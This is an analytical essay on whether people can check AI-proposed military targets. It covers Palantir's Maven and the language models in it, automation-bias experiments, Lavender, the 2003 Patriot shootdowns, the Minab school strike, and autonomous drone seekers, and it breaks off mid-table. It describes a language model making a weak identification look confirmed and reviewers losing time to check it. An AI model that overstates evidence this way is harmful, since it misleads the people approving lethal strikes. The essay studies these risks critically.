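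Whether the person who fires can check a proposed target depends on the weapon. A pilot may have a camera that can see the target, while a rocket crew many kilometres away usually has only coordinates. The Department of War reports that, in one exercise, a rocket-artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while it practised loading its launcher onto a transport aircraft and deploying. A crew like that relies on someone at headquarters to keep watching the target and call them if anything changes.

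Faster communication can help because it leaves less time for the scene to change between headquarters' last look and the crew firing. General John Cogbill of the 18th Airborne Corps told a conference in August 2024 that the early exercises used AI to find possible targets and then passed them digitally to "a shooter" (MeriTalk, 2024). He said that such a pass could by then take less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET. But that figure covers only the time taken to send the data, not the time anyone spends checking it, and the speed is a benefit only if somebody does look.

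### What language models added

Maven's language models work on text, including text about what the image detectors have found, and don't pick out objects in images themselves. Manson told Bateman that the models speed up the steps around the detections.

In a 2023 Palantir demonstration that CSIS describes, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions in ordinary language and received proposed courses of action. In March 2026, Palantir described loading detections from drones and from another company's AI into an assistant that recommended next steps. Klare reports that since late 2024, when Anthropic's model Claude was added to the system, commanders have been able to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon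 has moved to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over how the military may use it.

A language model could help with verification by searching thousands of old reports and finding the one that describes a sawmill at the edge of the forest. But it could also make a weak identification look stronger. For example, one report might call an object a "possible launcher", and two others might repeat the first. If the model summarizes them as "multiple sources confirm a launcher", it drops the word "possible" and counts one source three times. A reviewer can catch this only by opening the original reports, which uses up some of the time the summary saved.

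Manson told Bateman that one safeguard is to have the model check its own answer before giving it. This may catch some careless errors, but it isn't an independent check. GZERO Media relays her view that the US military knows about problems such as made-up facts and a tendency to agree with the user, but doesn't yet have adequate fixes.

Some of Maven's reports may now have no human author. According to a SoylentNews article, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of the NGA said that by June 2026 the system would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with "no human hands" involved in producing or distributing it. The article doesn't specify whether a language model writes these reports. If one of them describes a launcher and is used as evidence for a strike, an approver who doubts the report will have no analyst to ask about it.

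### How many targets, and how many people

Published figures for Maven's speed count quite different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 with language models | Targets the system can process | Manson, through GZERO Media |
| 1,000 an hour | Recommendations the system can generate | Whitworth, through Tom's Hardware |
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target, as an Army goal | Probasco |
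| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets US forces attacked in Iran with the help of AI | Stanley's sworn statement, through Task & Purpose |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | All targets US forces struck in Iran | The White House, through Klare |

The last two rows come to about 500 and 340 strikes a day, well below the number of targets the system is supposed to be able to process. People may have rejected many of the proposals, or commanders may not have wanted to attack that many targets, but the figures don't show which.

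Much of the information about scale comes from a single reporter, Manson. Her figure of more than 179 data feeds appears in GZERO Media, CSIS and her interview with Bateman, but all three got it from her. CSIS ties the number to US Central Command in 2024 and cites industry sources who say it has since grown. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster. That matches the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day, but both may be the same claim from the same person.

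The best-known claim is that about 20 people now do work that once took 2,000. This claim came from the exercises Probasco studied. The 2,000 refers to a single targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which she says is widely regarded as the most efficient targeting cell in US military history.

The claim has become broader as others have repeated it. The Stack's *Palantir boasts of military AI target detection wins as growth surges* reports that Palantir used it to promote its software. *Integrated AI*, an online essay, quotes a Palantir architect who said "normally we would have 2,000 intelligence officers", which presents the staffing of one wartime cell as normal practice. Tech Brew applied the comparison to the war in Iran without citing how many people worked on targets there. *The world this wiki*, a personal site with notes on press coverage, gives a more modest figure from Joe O'Callaghan,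 who led Maven's development at the 18th Airborne Corps. He cited a classified study in which staff using Palantir's system could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. None of these sources reports whether the smaller staff caught as many wrong identifications as the larger one.

On the published numbers, twenty reviewers who each work 12 hours a day would have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and 2.9 minutes at 5,000. If two people had to review every target separately, each could spend only half as long.

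This workload is calculated rather than measured. The figure of 20 people comes from an exercise, while the daily totals are what the system can process, and no source describes 20 people reviewing 5,000 targets. In a real war, many headquarters would share the work, but reviewers would also have to eat, attend briefings and answer questions, so they would spend less than 12 hours a day looking at targets.

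A reviewer with only a few minutes to spend on a target may still be able to check it well, by asking for another drone pass and working on other targets until the pictures arrive. But a mobile launcher would stay pending until then, and commanders who want to hit it before it moves may not be willing to wait.

### When approval leads straight to the weapon

In some configurations of Palantir's software, people have little left to do after approving a target. Janes, a defence publisher, spoke to Palantir representatives in May 2026. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of the platform behind Maven can run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet.

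In another example, the platform sent a message over Link 16, a data link that Western militaries use, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot would only have to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead told Janes that a person remains in the loop and that the military decides how far to automate targeting, within the law. The account doesn't establish that US forces have used Maven this way in combat.

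The automated connection makes the approval more important, though it doesn't make the identification less accurate. In a slower process, the people who relay the order have time to notice that the drone video has changed. With the automated connection, the pilot may be the only person left who can stop the attack, and a pilot who sees just a symbol and coordinates has little basis for refusing. The soldier with the tablet could be better placed than anyone at headquarters to check the target if they can see the vehicle directly, but not if they see only the same yellow box on a smaller screen.

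Officials say people make every final decision. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said this about targets in Iran. President Trump told Time magazine that he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). Palantir says its software doesn't make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax published as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

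These statements fit what Palantir described to Janes, since a person approves the target or releases the missile in both of its examples. They would also be true if an officer spent only two seconds on each target before approving it. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it began helping Ukraine, was more direct. Kraus reports that Donahue agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and told her that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

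Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Congress may not be able to judge this for itself. House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers said he lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes and was "not looking for detail like that," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

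## How well people catch wrong identifications

A pilot or approver can stop a mistaken attack only if they are willing to disagree with the machine and have a reason to. Experiments have mostly tested people's willingness to disagree. Real attacks make it easier to judge whether reviewers had a reason to disagree, based on what they could see and do.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, for example by accepting the label "missile launcher" on a timber lorry. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example by overlooking a launcher that has no yellow box around it.

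The opposite problem is unwarranted distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A person rejects the machine's output in favor of their own judgment, even though the machine is more reliable. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

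An analyst who accepts 95 of 100 labels is relying on the software appropriately if those 95 are correct and the other five are wrong, so frequent agreement with a machine isn't in itself automation bias.

### Experiments with aircraft pictures

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents.

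Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After they answered, a "team member" usually recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and they could keep their own answer or switch. The survey described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

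Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. How readily they followed the AI depended on their background in the subject, which the survey measured by knowledge, experience and familiarity. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched after 20% of AI recommendations, those in the middle after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants who did better in practice also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

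These figures don't measure automation bias directly, because a switch counts the same whether the AI was right or wrong, and some of the people who switched were correcting their own mistakes. Most participants were also bad at the task. The average score in the five practice rounds was 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who follows AI advice than about overreliance on it.

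### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

This time the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect AI advice separately. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer themselves.

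| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which participants switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which the AI was right and participants didn't switch | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% look low partly because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The third row covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, which is closer to what a commander would want to know. In those rounds, the AI led cadets to the wrong answer about one time in 12, and members of the public nearly one time in five.

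Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. Their counts don't seem to support this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should be about 524 rounds with advice, which is close to the 516 in the table. So the table appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 44% would not be a rate of distrust.

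The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI helped, but say they can't prove it. In their statistical model, the groups still differed after accounting for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. But AI background did not itself predict who would follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that learning about AI made the difference. In addition, the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

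More encouragingly, cadets switched nearly twice as often for a team member described as extensively tested as for one still in training, while the young adults in the public sample made almost no distinction. Paying attention to testing is sensible as long as the description is true, but an officer who does so could be misled by a supplier that overstates how well it has tested a detector.

### From a survey to a targeting cell

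The cadets' 8% error rate does not estimate how often an officer would approve an attack on a wrongly labelled lorry. The survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned the cadets very little course credit. Nobody was waiting for their answers, and no commander had already said that the target was urgent. The task also listed three features for each aircraft and had a definite right answer, whereas a vehicle's shape does not show whether the people inside are farm workers.

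Participants in both experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas in Maven the yellow box is already on the image when the analyst first looks at it. Analysts who have not yet formed a view may be more likely to accept a wrong label, so the experiments may understate how often analysts miss the AI's mistakes.

The AI in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, so participants had plenty of reason to stay alert. Real detectors may be right far more often, which can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An improved detector might produce fewer wrong labels while its reviewers caught a smaller share of them. Nobody appears to have measured the sizes of these two effects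 in military target review, so it is unclear whether more or fewer mistakes would remain overall.

Neither experiment tested errors of omission. Participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the results don't show what people do when the software makes no recommendation.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about cursory review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army kept using Lavender after checking a sample of its results and finding that about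 10% were wrong.

If the officers described the check accurately, it could catch very few errors. It would expose a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. Every wrongly listed man would pass, which would mean up to 3,700 people if the 10% applied to the whole list. More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to look at other evidence.

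The Israeli military disputed the report, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the 20-second account. In a footnote citing later Washington Post reporting, they call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders were prepared to accept. If that is right, "automation bias" is the wrong term for what happened, because a reviewer may follow the rules carefully and still approve many wrong targets if commanders have set a permissive threshold. Both accounts could be partly true,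 since a permissive threshold doesn't rule out a hasty review. The public evidence doesn't show how long officers typically spent on a name or what they looked at.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. One battery hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and another hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically.

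According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. They sent a radio identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The crew were supervising the system and could have held fire, but they couldn't see the aircraft. Their only available check was a radio query, and the Tornado's failure to answer fit the false label because missiles don't answer either. The inquiry thought the Tornado's equipment for answering had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the aircraft nearby.

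The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the label had been right, the crew could have been killed while they waited. Their training hadn't prepared them well for that choice, because it had concentrated on recognising threats in general and not on spotting false alarms.

Horowitz and Kahn describe this as a cascade of human and machine failures, made worse by the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. It would therefore be unfair to blame only one crew's excessive trust in a computer. Kahn and colleagues argue that if personnel trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because they are following procedures, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote those procedures. Choosing operators who are less prone to automation bias wouldn't fix the procedures.

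### The Minab school strike

The people who approved the 28 February 2026 strike on the school in Minab had more ways to check their target than the Patriot crew did. The building was stationary, and current satellite images would have shown that it was a school.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the strike on an Iranian school in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). It has not published the results. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months and that Pentagon leaders planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, according to The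 Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not named a cause by 22 November, according to an Atlantic article relayed by 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

Most of what is known about the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials. They agree that US forces fired at the school because they were using old information.

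**Stale intelligence.** According to TRT World's *One of the most devastating military errors*, officials told the New York Times in March that officers at US Central Command had generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. CNN's sources, relayed by Aydogan, said that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, so many fixed sites had not been updated when the strikes began. This order reduces the risk of losing track of a launcher that drives away, but it doesn't account for changes in a building's use, such as the one in Minab.

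The Defense Intelligence Agency, Central Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency all help verify targets, and the New York Times wrote that many officers would have been responsible for confirming the data. Nobody has publicly explained why none of them corrected it. CNN reported that Central Command's civilian-harm unit had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the attack, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg that President Trump's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets.

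In March, unnamed officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause of the strike on an Iranian school and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed. Both statements can be true, because people can rely too much on software that is working correctly. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence.

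If those staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments couldn't test. CNN reported instead that there were alerts and commanders set them aside. Both accounts could be true if they describe different people or different software. The alerts may also have been too common to be much help. If most of the records were years out of date, a warning about age would have appeared beside a great many targets, not just the school.

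Maven may also have contributed by speeding up the work. Zee News reports that staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and that Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. No public evidence, including these figures, shows that software picked the school or that an image detector labelled it as a military site. The accounts so far support only the weaker claim that some people may have relied on software for a check it wasn't making.

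The number of deaths is also uncertain. The most detailed breakdown comes from the general prosecutor in Minab and appears in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

| Origin of the figure | Relayed by | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, March | Michigan Public | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| New York Times, March | TRT World | 175 | No separate figure |
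| Minab's general prosecutor, April | DeCamp | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media | Aydogan | 182 | 168 |
| UN-backed fact-finding mission, September | Hindustan Times | More than 150 | No separate figure |
| Bloomberg, October | The Straits Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| The Atlantic, November | 72news.ru | More than 170 | No separate figure |

The Iranian prosecutor's total also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The totals reported in March were higher, possibly because they included people whom officials had counted twice or later found alive, but no source explains the difference. The largest disagreement is over the number of children, where Iranian state media's figure is 48 higher than the prosecutor's.

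### Mistakes people make without AI

People also misidentify targets when no AI is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

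Ramos appeared to have three sources that agreed. By his account, though, the intercepts could show only that enemy fighters were somewhere nearby, and the snipers and gunners were looking at the same mountainside. The snipers and gunners had just heard that the enemy was approaching, which may have made them more likely to see anything that moved as an enemy fighter. People can pass a mistake to one another this way, as fusion software can, and extra human reviewers don't necessarily prevent it.

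Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants people to decide whether to kill. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground requires someone to judge intent and context. A child crouching by a road, for example, might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. I find this persuasive as an argument against trusting a detector's label alone, but less so as an argument that people judge such scenes well, since his own story is about a trained and experienced unit getting one wrong.

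In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls two deadlier errors in Afghanistan. A US strike on a medical facility in October 2015 killed at least 42 people, and a strike on misidentified people in August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US military called the first a tragic incident and the second a tragic mistake. These cases show that targets would still be misidentified without AI, but not whether AI would have made either strike less likely.

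Software might help most with dull checks that people skip under pressure. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence on a target for reasons to disqualify it. Zee News reports that one person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the function had already found some anomalies. Checking for reasons not to attack is a promising use of software, but one anonymous remark doesn't show how many bad records the function misses or how many of its warnings are false. Commanders who reportedly ignored the old alerts could also ignore these.

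### Comparing people, machines and both together

Armed forces say they have people work with machines, but those who debate which of the two makes more mistakes usually leave this arrangement out. A person and a machine together can do better than either alone if each catches the other's errors, but they can do worse than the better of the two if the weaker one keeps overruling the stronger.

In the 2024 US military tests mentioned earlier, analysts identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Suppose an analyst and Maven examine the same 100 objects and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on about 50 objects and both wrong on about 6. Only the analyst will be right on about 34, and only Maven on about 10.

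Working without Maven, an analyst would get 84 right. An analyst who always accepted Maven's answer would get 60, and one who tossed a coin at each disagreement would get 72. One who always knew whether to trust their own answer or Maven's would get 94. Maven's advice can therefore correct up to 10 of the analyst's mistakes, but it can also lead the analyst to replace up to 34 correct answers with wrong ones. It improves the result only if the analyst accepts correct advice at more than 3.4 times the rate of wrong advice.

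That ratio changes with conditions. Air Force Times also reports that Maven's accuracy in the same data fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. At 30%, an analyst still right 84% of the time would have to be about 12 times as likely to accept a good correction as a bad one. The analyst would probably get worse in bad weather too, but no figure for analysts in those conditions is available. If the detector were better than the analyst, the analyst could instead lower the total by overruling it too often. The figures are two years old and may no longer describe Maven.

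A proper test would compare analysts working alone, software working alone, and analysts working with the software on the same cases. The organisers would need to know what each object was, which is a reason to use an exercise with real vehicles and decoys in known places. Combat records are a poor substitute, because a force seldom learns what an object was after deciding not to attack it. Targets should also be as rare in the test as they are in the field, because a reviewer who accepts nearly everything can look competent when half the objects are launchers.

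The results would have to list false alarms and missed targets separately, along with the time spent on each case. A commander might prefer a combined team that was slightly less accurate but ten times as fast, and should at least know how many more wrong identifications to expect from it. It would also help to add a fourth group of analysts who record their own answers before seeing the software's label. Comparing them with analysts who see the label first would show how much it sways people.

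The participants should be experienced targeting staff who do the work for days, because people who stay attentive for 12 minutes may not stay attentive through a week of mostly correct labels. Some cases should pair an accurate picture with an outdated record, as in Minab. Others should lack an alert that ought to be there, because without such cases the test would miss errors of omission, as the aircraft experiments did.

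No such comparison appears to be public for Maven or any similar system. The published results of the Army exercises that made Maven's reputation cover staffing and speed, not wrong identifications. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* says many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. The common assurance that a human reviewer will catch the software's mistakes is also untested.

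## Onboard seekers: what is decided before launch

A reviewer can catch a wrong label only if they can see it before the weapon strikes. With an onboard seeker, the model may not label a target until the weapon is many kilometres from anyone who could check the label. The people who launch the weapon still influence what it hits, but some of their judgements are about an area of ground rather than a particular vehicle.

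### Three modes

Seekers differ most, for the purposes of human control, in what a person has identified before the software takes over.

| Mode | What a person has identified | What the seeker does next | In the launcher case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock before launch | One particular object | Follows it | A pilot sees the launcher on a screen, locks the missile onto it and fires |
| Lock on live video | One particular object, seen through the weapon's camera in flight | Follows it, alone if necessary | An operator flies a drone over the forest, spots the launcher and marks it |
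| Search by class | A type of object and an area | Looks for a match and attacks it | A crew sends a drone to the forest to attack any launcher it detects |

With lock before launch, the crew can look at the object for as long as the situation allows. People can also verify the target before launch when a cruise missile is aimed at a fixed target. According to TWZ, a military news site, planners program such a missile to look for one target in one area and to abort if the match isn't close enough. The seeker may not find the target until late in the flight, but people chose it in advance. They can still be wrong about what a building is used for, as at Minab, and an accurate seeker will then guide the missile to the wrong place.

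In Ukraine, operators usually lock a drone onto its target while watching live video. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the process to Business Insider, and El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays his account. The operator identifies the target by eye and marks it for the guidance software, which then tracks it. If Russian jamming cuts the video or command link, the drone continues towards the marked object.

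The operator has usually identified the target shortly before impact. The TFL-1, a widely sold Ukrainian module, guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the operator has seen the target less than 20 seconds before impact.

The operator may not see the target clearly, though. A user of one Ukrainian system told Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and put a square on it when the person may not see it at all. An operator who accepts that square has marked a particular object without identifying it. The operator is in much the same position as an analyst looking at one of Maven's yellow boxes, except that the picture may improve as the drone approaches, before the link fails.

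When a seeker searches by class, nobody has picked out a specific object. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The idea predates cheap drones. TWZ notes that some advanced anti-ship missiles can carry a library of target types and use rules the crew sets before launch to select among the ships they find.

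### Why "AI-guided" can mean any of them

All three modes can use a trained model, and the same camera and computer can support more than one of them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the phrase "AI-guided" what the operator did.

Accounts differ on how autonomous the Hornet is, an attack drone that Perennial Autonomy makes and Ukraine uses. The Straits Times opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) describes Hornets as locking on to targets around Mariupol and striking them "all without human intervention". According to Zhluktenko, the operator picks the target, and the software finishes the attack because steep dives tend to break the drone's satellite connection. Janes (2026) lists the Hornet's optical system as one for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement".

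These descriptions may be less contradictory than they look. Janes lists what the equipment can do, and Zhluktenko was explaining how crews use it. A seeker that can detect vehicles by itself can also follow a vehicle that an operator has marked. Neither account shows how crews flew the drones at Mariupol. The opinion article doesn't distinguish a drone that finished an attack alone from one that chose its own target.

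Official statistics have the same gap. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, Hindustan Times reports. The ministry also said that a human decides whether to use the technology, but that would be true in all three modes because someone always launches the drone. The increase could reflect better guidance or a tenfold rise in the number of AI-guided drones launched.

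### What people settle before a search by class

People who launch a weapon that searches for a class of target must make several decisions before launch that an operator with live video can make later. AGARD's *Precision Terminal Guidance for Munitions* (1997), a NATO advisory report, already treated the target data and the choice of seeker modes as matters to settle before launch. It warned that long-range weapons can depend critically on the accuracy of the data the crew loads.

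**Target classes.** Developers determine which classes a seeker can recognise when they choose its training images, perhaps months before anyone plans the attack. The crew can at most choose among those classes. A class is suitable only if every member of it in the search area is a valid target. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so even a seeker that recognises T-72s perfectly could attack a friendly one. Fuel tanks are a less suitable class than missile launchers, which are always military, because a fuel tank may supply a village rather than an army.

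The crew may be able to add conditions. TWZ suggests that software could distinguish moving vehicles from stationary ones, to avoid wasting a drone on a wreck. A rule to attack only moving vehicles would also spare parked civilian lorries, but not moving ones.

**Search area.** Planners can draw a box on a map and program the weapon to attack only inside it. This limit works only if the weapon knows its own position. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes how some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate where jamming blocks satellite signals, by comparing roads, rivers and other terrain below them with stored satellite images. If the software mistakes one river bend for another, the drone may search a village that the planners had excluded.

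**Duration.** A longer search makes the weapon more likely to find the launcher, but it also gives other vehicles more time to drive into the area. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons that attack air-defence sites. The American HARM missile has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, while Israel's Harpy can search for two and a half hours. The crew's knowledge of the area is therefore much more likely to stay accurate throughout a HARM's flight than throughout a Harpy's search.

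Planners also have to decide what happens if time runs out before the weapon finds a target. TWZ lists returning home, attacking a fixed target programmed as a fallback, and self-destructing. The last two still set off explosives, so planners also need to check the place where that would happen.

TWZ points out that two armies could buy the same drone and set its match threshold very differently. An army fighting for survival might accept a weak match so it can make more attacks, while one under pressure to protect civilians might require a strong match. Outsiders couldn't tell how the threshold was set by looking at the airframe. The crew may not know much more if the manufacturer set it, or if all they have is a number like 0.9 that was never calibrated for the terrain they are flying over.

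**Intelligence about civilians and friendly forces.** A seeker trained to recognise launchers has no information about a market that opens at noon or a friendly patrol due back at dusk. People have to account for these facts in the other settings, such as by moving the edge of the search area or ending the search at 11:30. Anything they learn after launch cannot change the attack unless they can still communicate with the weapon. A drone flying 200 kilometres at 150 km/h takes 80 minutes to arrive, so a report that was current at launch will be over an hour old when the search begins.

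An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said an operator could send a drone to an area, where it would search by itself. He thought full autonomy had serious limitations because an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Ukraine seems to have reached a similar conclusion. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukraine keeps people choosing the targets of its deep-strike drones because those drones spend hours over civilian areas.

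### Verifying an area instead of an object

An officer who approves a search by class has to be satisfied that the force could lawfully attack anything the seeker is likely to match, anywhere in the box, at any time until the search ends. This is a much broader judgement than approving an attack on a particular launcher, which requires the officer to be satisfied that the vehicle is a launcher, that it belongs to the enemy and that the force may attack it now.

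Judging before launch what a seeker might find in an area can be easy or nearly impossible. In open sea containing only an enemy squadron, the officer may know more about every object in the area than an analyst knows about one blurred shape in a forest. On a motorway at harvest time, no amount of study would be enough. Brookings compares radar-hunting munitions to airborne mines, and the comparison fits here because soldiers who lay a mine judge the road, not the vehicle that will later set it off. However, the officer's judgement has to hold only until the munition's flight ends, whereas a land mine can remain dangerous for decades. Whether such an advance judgement satisfies the legal duty to verify a target is a separate question.

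The officer also needs to know how often the seeker is wrong, because it can mistake a civilian vehicle for a target even if the intelligence was accurate.

### The lookalike problem

Suppose the launcher has driven off before the drone arrives, leaving only civilian vehicles in the area. Some of them, such as cranes and timber lorries, look rather like launchers, and each of these has a 2% chance of producing a false match.

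If the seeker has a 0.98 chance of correctly passing over each lookalike and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes over all *n* of them is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is 18% with 10 lookalikes and 64% with 50, so in the busier area the seeker would attack a civilian vehicle more often than not.

The settings from the previous section all affect this calculation. If planners double the radius of a circular search area, its size quadruples, so 10 lookalikes become about 40 and the chance of a false match rises from 18% to 55%. On a road where ten timber lorries pass every hour, a drone that watches for two and a half hours will see about 25 of them, giving a 40% chance of a false match. A stricter threshold that cut the false-match rate to 0.5% would lower the chance for 50 lookalikes to 22%, but the seeker would also miss more real launchers.

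False matches are probably not independent, because the same model examines every lorry through the same camera in the same weather. If snow makes one lorry resemble a launcher, it will probably do the same to the next. Suppose the false-match rate is 0.5% on nine days in ten and 15.5% on the tenth, when there is snow on the ground. The average is still 2%.

| How the errors arise | At least one false match, 10 lookalikes | At least one false match, 50 lookalikes |
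|---|---|---|
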